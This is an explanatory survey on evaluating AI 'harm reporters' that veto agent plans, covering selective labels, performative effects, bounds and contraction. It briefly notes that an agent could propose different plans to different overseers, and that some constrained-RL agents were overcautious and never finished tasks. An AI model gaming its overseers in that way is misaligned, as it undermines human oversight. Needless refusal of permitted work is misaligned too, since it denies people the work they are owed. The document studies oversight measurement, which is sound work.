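*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how selection affects planning with world models. The planners score up to 9,000 candidate action sequences per plan by how far the predicted final state is from a goal image. When a plan failed, the researchers had the model score a solution known to work. If the known solution scored better than every candidate, the search had missed it. If a failing candidate scored at least as well, the scoring was at fault.

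On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, scoring was the problem. When the researchers computed the score from the states that the robot actually reached, a success scored better than a failure 94% of the time. That rate fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when they used the model's predictions of those same states instead. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

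On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, failures during development came mostly from weak search rather than bad scoring. In 17 of 20 failures, the model rated the known solution better than every recorded candidate. When Jia and colleagues made the PushT models less precise, those failures became scoring failures too. The optimizer's curse therefore seems to matter most when prediction errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. In their analysis, the top-rated of N candidates is overrated by about σ√(2 log N) if the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ and the candidates differ little in reality. This overestimate grows in proportion to σ but only slowly with N, so a better model should help more than a shorter search. However, these experiments measured distance to a goal, and a harm reporter's errors might behave differently.

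Evidence about predicted harm comes from *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The agent's *cost critic* predicts how much cost will follow from an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' predictions in two standard methods with the true costs, estimated by averaging over 1,000 episodes. In several environments, the critics consistently predicted too little cost during training. Gao and colleagues explain this in the same way as the optimizer's curse. When the agent exceeds its limit, it shifts towards actions with low predicted cost, which are disproportionately the ones whose cost the critic underestimates.

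These agents kept acting and receiving the true costs, which could have corrected their critics' errors. The critics still underestimated costs, perhaps because the policy kept moving to new underestimates faster than training removed the old ones. The agents had no world model, so the result applies to the agents discussed here only by analogy. Drawing on other studies, *Towards Safe World Models* reaches the compatible conclusion that a plan can meet a predicted cost limit even when the prediction is wrong.

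Designers often respond by making the critic pessimistic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and judges safety by an upper estimate based on all of them, which allows fewer policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions so that the policy learns to avoid them. Both methods learn from fixed data. If an agent kept learning from its own runs, the actions it avoided would stay unfamiliar and keep their high predicted costs, so false alarms would go uncorrected.

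Agents show some sign of over-caution in practice. In the experiments of *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several competing methods kept costs low by staying in safe areas and never finishing the task. Their critics may have overestimated the risks, but an agent may also stay in safe areas because its reward for finishing is too small.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many false alarms persist in a world-model agent whose reporter decides which plans run. Counting them would require running the blocked plans, which would also correct them. Zheng and colleagues could count their two false alarms only because they let the flagged grasps go ahead. In normal use, the robot would have stopped both times and neither success would have been recorded.

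## How far can existing records make up for the missing outcomes?

A lab can run a blocked plan to find out what it would have done. If the lab won't take that risk, it still has records of what each plan looked like, who reviewed it and, if it ran, whether it caused harm. How much the lab can learn from these records about the plans that never ran depends mostly on whether different reviewers made different decisions.

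### Worst-case bounds

In the original example the overseers ran 800 plans, of which 48 caused harm, and vetoed 200. At best, none of the 200 would have caused harm, which gives 48 harms in 1,000 plans, or 4.8%. At worst, all 200 would have, which gives 248 harms, or 24.8%. The true rate of 12% lies in between. In symbols,

P(Y = 1, D = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0).

The two ends differ by P(D = 0), the share of plans that the overseers vetoed. More plans from the same overseers would make the estimate of each end more precise but wouldn't bring the ends closer together. Economists call the two ends *Manski bounds*, after Charles Manski.

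To narrow the range, the lab has to assume something about the vetoed plans.

| Assumption about the 200 vetoed plans | Harms if they had run | Harm rate over all 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 200 | 4.8% to 24.8% |
| At least as risky on average as the plans that ran (6%) | 12 to 200 | 6.0% to 24.8% |
| At least as risky, but no more than ten times as risky | 12 to 120 | 6.0% to 16.8% |
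| The warning sign makes no difference to risk | 12 | 6.0% |

The ranges in the first three rows contain the true rate because their assumptions are true. The vetoed plans have an average risk of 36%, six times that of the plans that ran. If the lab had assumed they were at most five times as risky, its range would have been 6.0% to 10.8%, which excludes the true rate. The last row uses the assumption built into the reporter with c = 0 and gives a single value, half the true rate. The record fits all of these assumptions equally well, so the lab has to justify its choice on other grounds.

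Bounds also show which decisions can be made from the record. If that reporter replaces the overseers, the record has no outcomes for the 160 plans the reporter newly approves, so the total is between 8 and 168 harms, compared with 48 under the overseers. The replacement reduces harm only if fewer than 25% of the newly approved plans cause harm, which the lab can't check.

If the overseers stay and the reporter only adds vetoes, every plan that runs under the new rule also ran under the old one. The record therefore gives the exact number of harms under the new rule, without any assumption about vetoed plans.

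### Contraction

This makes it possible to test a model fairly against stricter decision-makers. The method, called *contraction*, comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*. It needs several decision-makers who receive similar cases but approve different shares of them, and it has four steps:

1. Find the decision-maker who approves the largest share of cases, and keep only that person's cases.
2. Sort the approved cases by the model's predicted risk.
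3. Reject the riskiest, one at a time, until the share still approved matches that of a stricter decision-maker.
4. Divide the failures among the remaining cases by the number of cases the lenient decision-maker received, and compare the result with the stricter decision-maker's rate.

Suppose a stricter overseer reviews another thousand plans with the same mix. She vetoes the 200 with a warning sign, as the first overseers did, and also 160 of the other 800. She can't see the hidden flaw, so she picks those 160 at random with respect to it, and the 640 plans she runs cause about 38 harms. The reporter starts from the 800 plans that the first overseers ran and rejects the 160 it rates riskiest, which are the flawed ones. The remaining 640 caused 8 harms. Both approve 64% of submitted plans, but the harm rate per submitted plan is 0.8% with the reporter and 3.8% with the stricter overseer.

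Contraction can't evaluate a model at an approval rate higher than the most lenient decision-maker's. In the example it also never uses the reporter's estimate for a plan with a warning sign, because the first overseers ran no such plans. The reporters with c = 0, 5 and −5 would all get the same score, no matter how much their estimates for the vetoed plans differ. The good result therefore supports adding the reporter to the lenient overseers' veto, but it isn't evidence of how well the reporter would work on its own.

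Contraction also assumes that cases are assigned effectively at random. Otherwise, the lenient decision-maker may have had easier cases. The method further assumes that the lenient decision-maker is not unusually good at using information the model lacks, because the model's estimated performance would then include that person's skill.

### What contraction showed about bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to compare judges with an algorithm. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, whom a judge had to release or hold before trial. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and used the rest. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date, the only risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law. The researchers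 trained the algorithm on released defendants to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal record.

Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, though the court didn't assign judges by lot. Among cases from the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics seemed unrelated to the judge's leniency. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

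By jailing those extra defendants, the second group reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If the algorithm had picked the same number of extra defendants from those whom the most lenient judges released, the reduction would have been 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% by raising the share of defendants jailed by only 2.8 percentage points. The algorithm would have chosen all its extra defendants from the riskiest 12%, while only a third of the judges' extra defendants came from that group.

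These gains could have come from the lenient judges' private knowledge, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this. They trained a model only on defendants the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for defendants stricter judges had released. The predictions closely matched the real outcomes.

In the failed-backup example, a model trained on those overseers' record gives plans with only the warning sign a 10% risk of harm. If a stricter colleague who knows nothing about backups runs 40 such plans picked at random, about 12 cause harm instead of the predicted 4. The lab could see this mismatch in its own records.

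Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, which would mean releasing some people whom the judges had jailed. Contraction can't be used to evaluate that, so they assumed that jailed defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own release rate, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. They also tried a much harsher assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. Missed court dates still fell by about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original gain. Most of the benefit came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and the outcomes for those people were known.

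Another test simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them, as predicted by a model trained on the judges' decisions. This rule outperformed the judges it imitated, so what the judges noticed beyond the file seems to have made their decisions worse on average. That makes filled-in outcomes more believable for bail, but there is little reason to expect that checking whether a backup works makes engineers' decisions worse. All of these results also come from simulations that assume judges always follow the algorithm, and real judges might overrule it.

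### Differences between overseers as an instrument

Contraction uses differences between decision-makers to test a model. Those differences can also help estimate the risk of plans that some decision-makers vetoed. In statistics, an *instrument* is something that affects who gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. If a lab randomly assigns plans to overseers, the choice of overseer is an instrument, because it affects whether a plan runs but not what the plan would do if it ran.

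The table uses the plans from the backup example again. The half with a working backup have a 10% risk, and the other half have a 50% risk. Each overseer can tell the two halves apart and receives 100 of these plans at random.

| Overseer | Working backups: share run | Failed backups: share run | Plans run | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| More lenient about all plans | 80% | 40% | 60 | 14 |
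| More lenient about working backups only | 100% | 20% | 60 | 10 |

The strict overseer's own record gives a harm rate of 20%, which is too low. But the overseer who is more lenient about all plans ran 20 more of them and got 6 more harms, and 6 in 20 is 30%, the true average. In their general version of this calculation, Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write Z for the decision-maker and estimate the risk as

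Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two overseers, this is the number of extra harms divided by the number of extra plans run.

The calculation gives the risk of the extra plans, which may differ from the average. When the strict overseer is compared with the one who is more lenient only about plans with working backups, there are again 20 extra plans but only 2 extra harms, a risk of 10%. All of the extra plans had working backups, so this figure can't be used to estimate the risk of plans without them.

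Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right if and only if a further condition holds. Among cases with the same recorded features, the difference between two decision-makers' chances of approving a case must be uncorrelated with the case's risk. The first comparison meets this condition because the lenient overseer runs 20 percentage points more of both kinds. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings, and random assignment doesn't guarantee it.

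Without it, they derive a range for the true risk. The strict overseer ran 40 plans with 8 harms and vetoed 60, so between 8 and 68 of the 100 plans would have caused harm. For the overseer who is more lenient about all plans, the range is 14 to 54. Because plans are assigned at random, both overseers face the same true risk, apart from chance, so that risk must lie in both ranges, between 14% and 54%. The lower end rises when an overseer runs many harmful plans and the upper end falls when one runs many safe plans, so even an overseer with poor judgement can help narrow the range. For example, one who ran only the 50 plans with a failed backup would cause 25 harms and raise the lower end to 25%.

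A lab that blocks plans with a risk above 20% can't tell from an interval of 14% to 54% whether the plans are acceptable, but it can compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. Running the plans could mean accepting a risk 34 points over the limit, while blocking them could mean rejecting plans that are 6 points under it. Chen and colleagues train classifiers on the same principle, choosing the one with the least bad worst case across the interval, although they count both kinds of error equally.

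Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,459 loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who had some information that the model lacked, and hid the outcomes of the loans that these officers refused. Training on intervals worked better than training on approved loans alone, and the advantage grew as the officers relied more on their private information. It also worked better than the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's condition held. They suggest that the ratio is hard to estimate, and the backup example supports this. The estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 21 percentage points with 100 plans per overseer, and still about 7 points with 1,000 plans each.

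### Filling in outcomes from similar cases

Many labs will have no such differences to use and will have to extrapolate from plans that ran to plans that didn't. Lenders have long faced this problem. Some train and test only on approved loans, while others use "reject inference", which fills in outcomes for refused applicants or reweights the approved ones to resemble them (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*).

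To extrapolate, a lender estimates how the outcome depends on the recorded features among approved applicants, then applies that estimate to everyone. Coston and colleagues use extrapolation to search for models that treat demographic groups as similarly as possible while remaining about as accurate as an existing model. They measure differences between groups across all applicants, because a model can look fair among approved applicants but not among the rest. In their experiments, extrapolation could achieve smaller differences than reweighting.

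Like reweighting, extrapolation goes wrong when approval depended on something unrecorded. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which judges never release young defendants who have a gang tattoo, and the file doesn't record tattoos. Filling in outcomes from released defendants would then give every young defendant the risk of those without a gang tattoo.

Recording more features doesn't help with plans that nobody runs. In the thousand-plan example, the labels don't determine c, the effect of the warning sign. Depending on the value of c, extrapolation can give any overall harm rate between the worst-case bounds of 4.8% and 24.8%. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the record contains everything the experts knew.

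Coston and colleagues propose searching a set of good models, which suggests a useful check. A lab could train many reporters that fit the labelled plans equally well and compare their estimates for the vetoed plans. Wide disagreement would show that the labels aren't enough to determine those estimates. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since similar networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

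### Heart attacks and misleading scores

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how wrong an extrapolated score can be, even when it does well on every labelled case. The paper examines models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Doctors can confirm this condition only by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for patients they suspect of having it.

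Schubert and colleagues trained three large ECG models to predict which tested patients at a US hospital would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among tested patients, the models scored a patient who had either procedure above one who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. For patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, they compared the scores with heart attacks, deaths and other serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. In this group, the models scored a patient who had such an event above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

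Schubert and colleagues attribute this to doctors' reasons for testing. Some forms of the disease show up clearly on an ECG, but others may not. Doctors usually test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore accompany a high risk of disease, and the model learns that association.

In one version of the simulation, 70% of disease is invisible on the ECG and doctors rely heavily on other signs. These settings imply that tested patients with the most normal ECGs have a 75% chance of disease, compared with 56% for those with the most abnormal ones. Among untested patients, the figures are 14% and 56%. A score that estimates risk perfectly for tested patients ranks untested patients correctly only 38% of the time. Reweighting by the ECG alone leaves this figure unchanged, while weights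 that also use the other signs raise it to 64%. Training only on the forms of disease that the ECG can show also raises it to 64%.

The hospital data can't separate the effect of testing as cleanly, because the outcome changed along with the patients. One model trained on a second hospital's data learned to detect unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG. For 30-day events, it ranked untested patients correctly 31% of the time, but it also did poorly among tested patients (40%), so some of its failure comes from the change of outcome. Another model, trained to detect blocked arteries, did better among untested patients (71%) than among tested ones (63%), which fits the explanation that visible disease is a safer training target.

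A similar reversal could occur in harm reporters, even though overseers run the plans they consider safe, whereas doctors test the patients they are worried about. Suppose a plan with the warning sign has a 0.5% risk of harm if its backup works and a 59.5% risk if it doesn't, and overseers run such plans only when the backup works. The average risk across all plans with the sign is still 30%, but the ones that run cause harm 0.5% of the time, less than the 1.25% for plans with neither sign nor flaw. A reporter trained on these outcomes would learn to predict less harm when the warning sign is present.

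Schubert and colleagues could detect the problem because untested patients still had heart attacks, and hospitals recorded them. Vetoed plans offer no such check.

### Human overseers and automated vetoes

An AI lab could meet some of these conditions more easily than a court. It can assign plans to overseers at random, record who reviewed each one, and save the latent state the reporter relies on. If the overseers differ in strictness, the lab can then use contraction to test whether a reporter chooses additional plans to veto better than the stricter overseers do. Comparing overseers can also narrow the bounds on outcomes for plans that some of them would approve. But none of this helps with plans that every overseer vetoes, whether because they share a judgement or because they follow the same company rule. The comparison also fails if the agent can tell who will review a plan and proposes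 different plans to different overseers.

A single fixed automated veto makes the same decision on every plan with the same X, so there are no differences to use. The denominator in Chen and colleagues' formula is zero, and combining intervals doesn't narrow them. The lab can still tell from the record what a stricter veto would have prevented. But for plans the existing veto blocked, the lab can only extrapolate or use worst-case bounds, which are as wide as the share of plans blocked. Older records may help if the lab has changed the veto's limit over time, but the agent has probably changed too, so its plans before and after may not be comparable. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same month for a similar reason.

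Even with several human overseers, the comparison assumes that a plan does the same damage whoever approves it. Suppose the overseer who is more lenient about all plans also takes a fresh backup before each run, which cuts her harms from 14 to 7. She then has 20 more runs than the strict overseer but one fewer harm, so the formula gives the plans a risk of −5%.

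## What does an outcome label mean once people act on the warning?

An outcome label records what happened when a plan ran with whatever precautions people had taken. The overseer who took a fresh backup before each run had a correct label for every plan, but her record contained no evidence of what those plans would have done without the backups. When people take such precautions because of a reporter's warning, the warning changes the outcome that later becomes the reporter's training label. Researchers call this a *performative effect*.

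### Baseline risk and observed risk

So far Y has stood for one outcome per plan, but now each plan needs two. Y(0) is 1 if the plan would cause harm when it runs and nobody acts on the report. Y(1) is 1 if it would cause harm when the overseers respond to the report, for example by adding a safeguard. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*, because only one of them ever becomes real. If A is 1 when the overseers respond and 0 when they don't, the outcome label is Y(A), and the two risks are

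baseline risk = P(Y(0) = 1 | X),

observed risk = P(Y(A) = 1 | X).

The 160 plans that have only the hidden flaw have a baseline risk of 25%. Suppose a reporter detects the flaw and correctly reports 25%. The overseers respond by running each of these plans on a copy of the data first, which cuts the risk to 5% and the number of harms from 40 to 8. In the record, though, harm followed only 5% of the plans that the reporter rated at 25%, so the warning looks five times too high.

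Training on these labels penalises the correct warning. The average log loss on the 160 plans is 0.34 for a report of 25% and 0.20 for a report of 5%. The labels also contain less evidence of the flaw, because flawed plans now cause harm only four times as often as sound ones, down from 20 times. If the safeguard cut the risk of flawed plans to 1.25%, the same as for sound plans, a reporter could match the harm rates in the labels exactly without detecting the flaw.

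An overseer needs different risk estimates for different decisions. If she is choosing between vetoing the plan and running it as proposed, she needs the baseline risk. If the plan will run with the usual safeguard, she needs the observed risk. To decide whether to keep the safeguard, she needs both, because its benefit is the difference between them. Here the safeguard lowers the risk from 25% to 5%, preventing one harm for every five plans. An overseer who sees only the 5% might conclude that the safeguard is unnecessary and remove it, which would raise the risk back to 25%.

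### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling warnings

A prediction is *self-defeating* if people's response makes the predicted outcome less likely, and *self-fulfilling* if their response makes it more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, illustrates both with hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow up with them and prevent it. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment.

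A warning can cause the harm it predicts if people respond by withdrawing support from the plan. Suppose a reporter mistakenly assigns a 25% risk of harm to each of 100 plans. Their actual risk is 10%, because an engineer watches them and stops them at the first sign of trouble. After the warning, her manager moves her to more promising work, the risk rises to 25%, and the plans cause 25 harms instead of 10. The reporter looks perfectly calibrated, although it overestimated the original risk and the response to its warning caused 15 of the harms.

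*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example. A hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They no longer get ECMO, so their survival may fall further. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of them receives ECMO.

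*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts predictions as self-fulfilling when they change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. For example, doctors might withdraw treatment because they predict a patient will die, when the patient would have died even with treatment. The prediction was right, but the death is poor evidence of that, because the patient would have died after withdrawal even if the prediction had been wrong.

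None of this happens if people ignore the reporter. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool recommending job programmes for unemployed people. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. If people ignored a reporter this much, its outcome labels would measure the baseline risk, but it would prevent very little harm.

### Evidence from medicine

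A model's accuracy can rise after deployment because the model is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of these patients because radiotherapy has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients most likely to survive, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

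In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The usual measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC, here the chance that it scores a survivor above a non-survivor, with ties counting half. When everyone gets treatment, the AUC is 60%. Once the model is in use and patients with fast tumours go untreated, the AUC rises to 71%, because 20 more patients with poor predictions have died.

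The opposite happens with a useful harm reporter. Suppose that, among the 800 plans without a warning sign, the reporter gives the flawed ones a higher risk than the sound ones. Before anyone acts on its warnings, its AUC is 84%. Once the overseers add safeguards to the flawed plans, total harms fall from 48 to 16 and the AUC falls to 65%. A lab that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the reporter, even though the AUC fell because acting on its warnings prevented harm.

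Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. The table applies their result to safeguards.

| Plans with safeguards before the reporter | Plans with safeguards afterwards | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High predicted risk | More harm | Less harm |
| All | High predicted risk | Less harm | More harm |
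| None | Low predicted risk | Less harm | More harm |
| All | Low predicted risk | More harm | Less harm |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row and the flawed plans in the first. The result holds because only one group's treatment changes, so any change in AUC must come from that group's outcomes. It assumes that there are only two kinds of case, that their proportions stay the same, and that the earlier policy treated everyone or no one. Real records rarely meet these conditions, so the table is more useful as evidence that the AUC can mislead than as a method for interpreting it. In an earlier preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) ran numerical experiments with settings they considered reasonable and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points.

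Altered outcomes can also damage the next model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions. The admissions came from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results:

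| Simulated scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A model that predicts death goes into use, then developers retrain it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A kidney-injury model goes into use, then developers build a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Both models go into use at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

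Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. A likely reason for the losses is that treatment saves some very sick patients, who then enter the training data as survivors. The new model has more trouble telling these patients from those who were never in danger. The figures depend on how the simulation represented doctors' responses and the effects of treatment, so we can't use them to estimate how large the losses would be in a real hospital.

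The second scenario would matter for a lab with several reporters. If a warning about data loss leads engineers to test a plan on a copy first, the test may also prevent an outage. A reporter trained to predict outages would then learn from altered outcomes even if nobody had seen its reports.

Developers face this problem with models in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version and might act on them, so the developers identified performative effects as a practical problem for the new version.

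### Why good calibration is not enough

Economists worried about self-defeating forecasts long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast would change the economic activity it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the reply to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true.

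Their answer uses a function R, where R(r) is the outcome that follows if someone publishes the prediction r. Both r and R(r) lie between 0 and 1. A prediction comes true if R(r) = r. At r = 0 the outcome can't be below the prediction, and at r = 1 it can't be above it. If R is continuous, R(r) must therefore equal r for at least one prediction.

Suppose the share of flawed plans that get a safeguard rises linearly with the report, from none at 0% to all at 25%. Then R(r) = 0.25 − 0.8r over this range, and R(r) = r when r is about 13.9%.

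| Report for each flawed plan | Share with a safeguard | Observed risk | Harms in 160 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 40 |
| 5% | 20% | 21% | 34 |
| 13.9% | 56% | 13.9% | 22 |
| 25% | 100% | 5% | 8 |

The report of 13.9% is the only one that matches the rate of harm that follows it, but 13.9% is neither the risk without safeguards nor the risk with them. That report also leads to almost three times as many harms as the warning of 25%, because overseers who receive it protect only about half of the plans.

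Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent prediction exists if R is continuous, but they didn't provide an efficient way to find one from data. R also isn't continuous when people act on a fixed limit. If the overseers add the safeguard only when the report exceeds 20%, the risk is 25% after a report of 20% or less and 5% after a higher one, so no report matches the risk that results from it.

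Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves both problems by letting the predictor randomise. His method learns from a sequence of cases, predicting each one and then observing its outcome. For each new prediction, the final predictor picks one of the prediction rules from that sequence at random. Perdomo proves that its predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and within many chosen groups of cases, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n cases. The proof assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the features of the cases, and it doesn't need R to be continuous.

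With the 20% limit, a randomising reporter could report exactly 20% three quarters of the time and 20.01% the rest of the time. A report of 20% leaves the risk at 25%, and a report of 20.01% lowers it to 5%, so harm follows 20% of the plans overall. The reports look calibrated unless someone compares the plans rated 20% with those rated 20.01%. But the 160 plans cause 32 harms, four times as many as when every plan gets a warning of 25%.

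Perdomo uses a similar construction to show that calibrated predictions can be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that switches between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always predicting 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time, and always predicting 100% makes it happen 99% of the time, but both give an error of 0.01. If the event were harm, the squared error would therefore be no reason to prefer always predicting 0% to always predicting 100%.

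Calibration both before and after deployment is no better as a sign of safety. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model calibrated at both times is useless for decisions, in the sense that using it leaves the pattern of outcomes unchanged. If a report matches the frequency of harm for each kind of plan before deployment, and the same report still matches it afterwards, the frequency hasn't changed. Such a reporter might save money by letting overseers drop safeguards that never worked, but it hasn't reduced the harm.

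If harm follows 25% of the plans that a reporter gave a 25% chance of harm, the lab therefore can't tell whether the reporter's warnings were correct before anyone acted on them. The overseers may have ignored correct warnings, or they may have acted on wrong ones and made them come true.

### Learning the baseline risk from recorded reports

Each run reveals only one of Y(0) and Y(1), so a label for the baseline risk exists only when nobody acted on the report. An altered outcome is therefore also a kind of missing outcome. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described both problems together in a 1978 paper on why people stay confident in poor judgements. Someone who selects job applicants usually learns only how the accepted ones turn out, and acceptance may itself improve their performance through training or encouragement.

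A lab can recover the baseline risk if overseers sometimes fail to act on a warning for reasons unrelated to the plan's danger. Suppose a staff shortage means that only 120 of the 160 flawed plans get a safeguard. Those 120 cause 6 harms, and the other 40 cause 10. If the lab records only the plans and their outcomes, it sees 16 harms in 160 plans, or 10%, which is neither the risk with a safeguard nor the risk without one. If it also records which plans had safeguards, it can calculate both: 5% with a safeguard and a baseline of 25% without. But if the overseers skip the safeguard on plans they privately know to be safer, this method fails for the same reason that reweighting failed in the backup example.

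*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. In the staff-shortage example, a lab could ignore the 120 plans with safeguards and count each of the other 40 four times. But if the overseers always act on warnings, they influence the outcome of every flawed plan, and giving those outcomes little weight would leave the reporter with little evidence about the flaw.

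Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study what a lab can learn if it records the report that people saw. Their target is

M(x, r) = E[Y | X = x, do(report = r)],

the average outcome for cases with features x if someone sets the report to r, whatever the model would have said. The baseline risk is M(x, r) at a value of r that prompts no response. To estimate M, they train a second model that takes both the features and the recorded prediction as inputs.

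This doesn't work in general if the features completely determine the report. Suppose every flawed plan gets a report of 25% and 5% of flawed plans lead to harm, while every sound plan gets a report of 1.25% and 1.25% of sound plans lead to harm. The record is equally consistent with a flaw that has a baseline risk of 25% and a warning that prevents four fifths of the harm, or a flaw that has a baseline risk of 5% and a warning that everyone ignores. Positivity fails again because no flawed plan ever ran with a low report.

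Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that M can be learned under any of three conditions. The simplest is randomness in the reports. If every kind of plan sometimes gets each report a future reporter might give it, the lab can compare similar plans that got different reports. Randomness in people's decisions can do the same, as in the staff shortage. Deliberately randomizing reports would mean withholding some correct warnings, which could be dangerous.

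The lab can also separate the two effects when the report is a more complicated function of the features than the direct risk is. Suppose the outcome is αx + βr, where αx is the direct risk and r = γx² + ξx is the report. The outcome then contains the term βγx², which can only have come through the report. The lab knows γ because it built the reporter, so it can work out β and then α. If γ = 0, both effects are linear in x and the lab can't separate them. But the method assumes that the direct risk is linear. A harm reporter is trained to match the real risk, so there is little reason to expect its output to be more complicated than the direct risk.

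The third condition requires predictions that take only a few values, such as "flagged" and "not flagged". If the lab flags plans with a predicted risk above 20%, plans at 19.9% and 20.1% should be almost equally dangerous apart from the effect of the flag. The difference in harm between them measures that effect. To apply this measurement to other plans, the lab has to assume that the flag lowers every plan's risk by the same number of percentage points.

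That assumption fails for a safeguard that prevents four fifths of all harm, and the error is largest for the most dangerous plans. Near the limit, the safeguard cuts the risk from 20% to 4%, or by 16 points. A plan with a baseline risk of 60% would have an observed risk of 12%, and adding back 16 points would give 28%, less than half the true figure.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions by adding simulated performative effects to census data on income, with 200,000 training examples. When the features completely determined the predictions and none of the conditions held, a model that included the predictions as an input had larger errors on data collected under a new predictor than a model that ignored them, because it fit the whole outcome as an effect of the prediction. A little noise in the predictions was enough for the first model to separate the effect of the prediction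 from the effect of the features. The researchers still recommend changing a deployed predictor gradually, because errors grow as its predictions move away from those in the training data.

Recording predictions takes little effort, but it has to be done when they are made. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid as recommending that health systems promptly start tracking the people whom predictions affect. A lab would want to save each report with the latent state it came from, and to record who saw the report and what they did.

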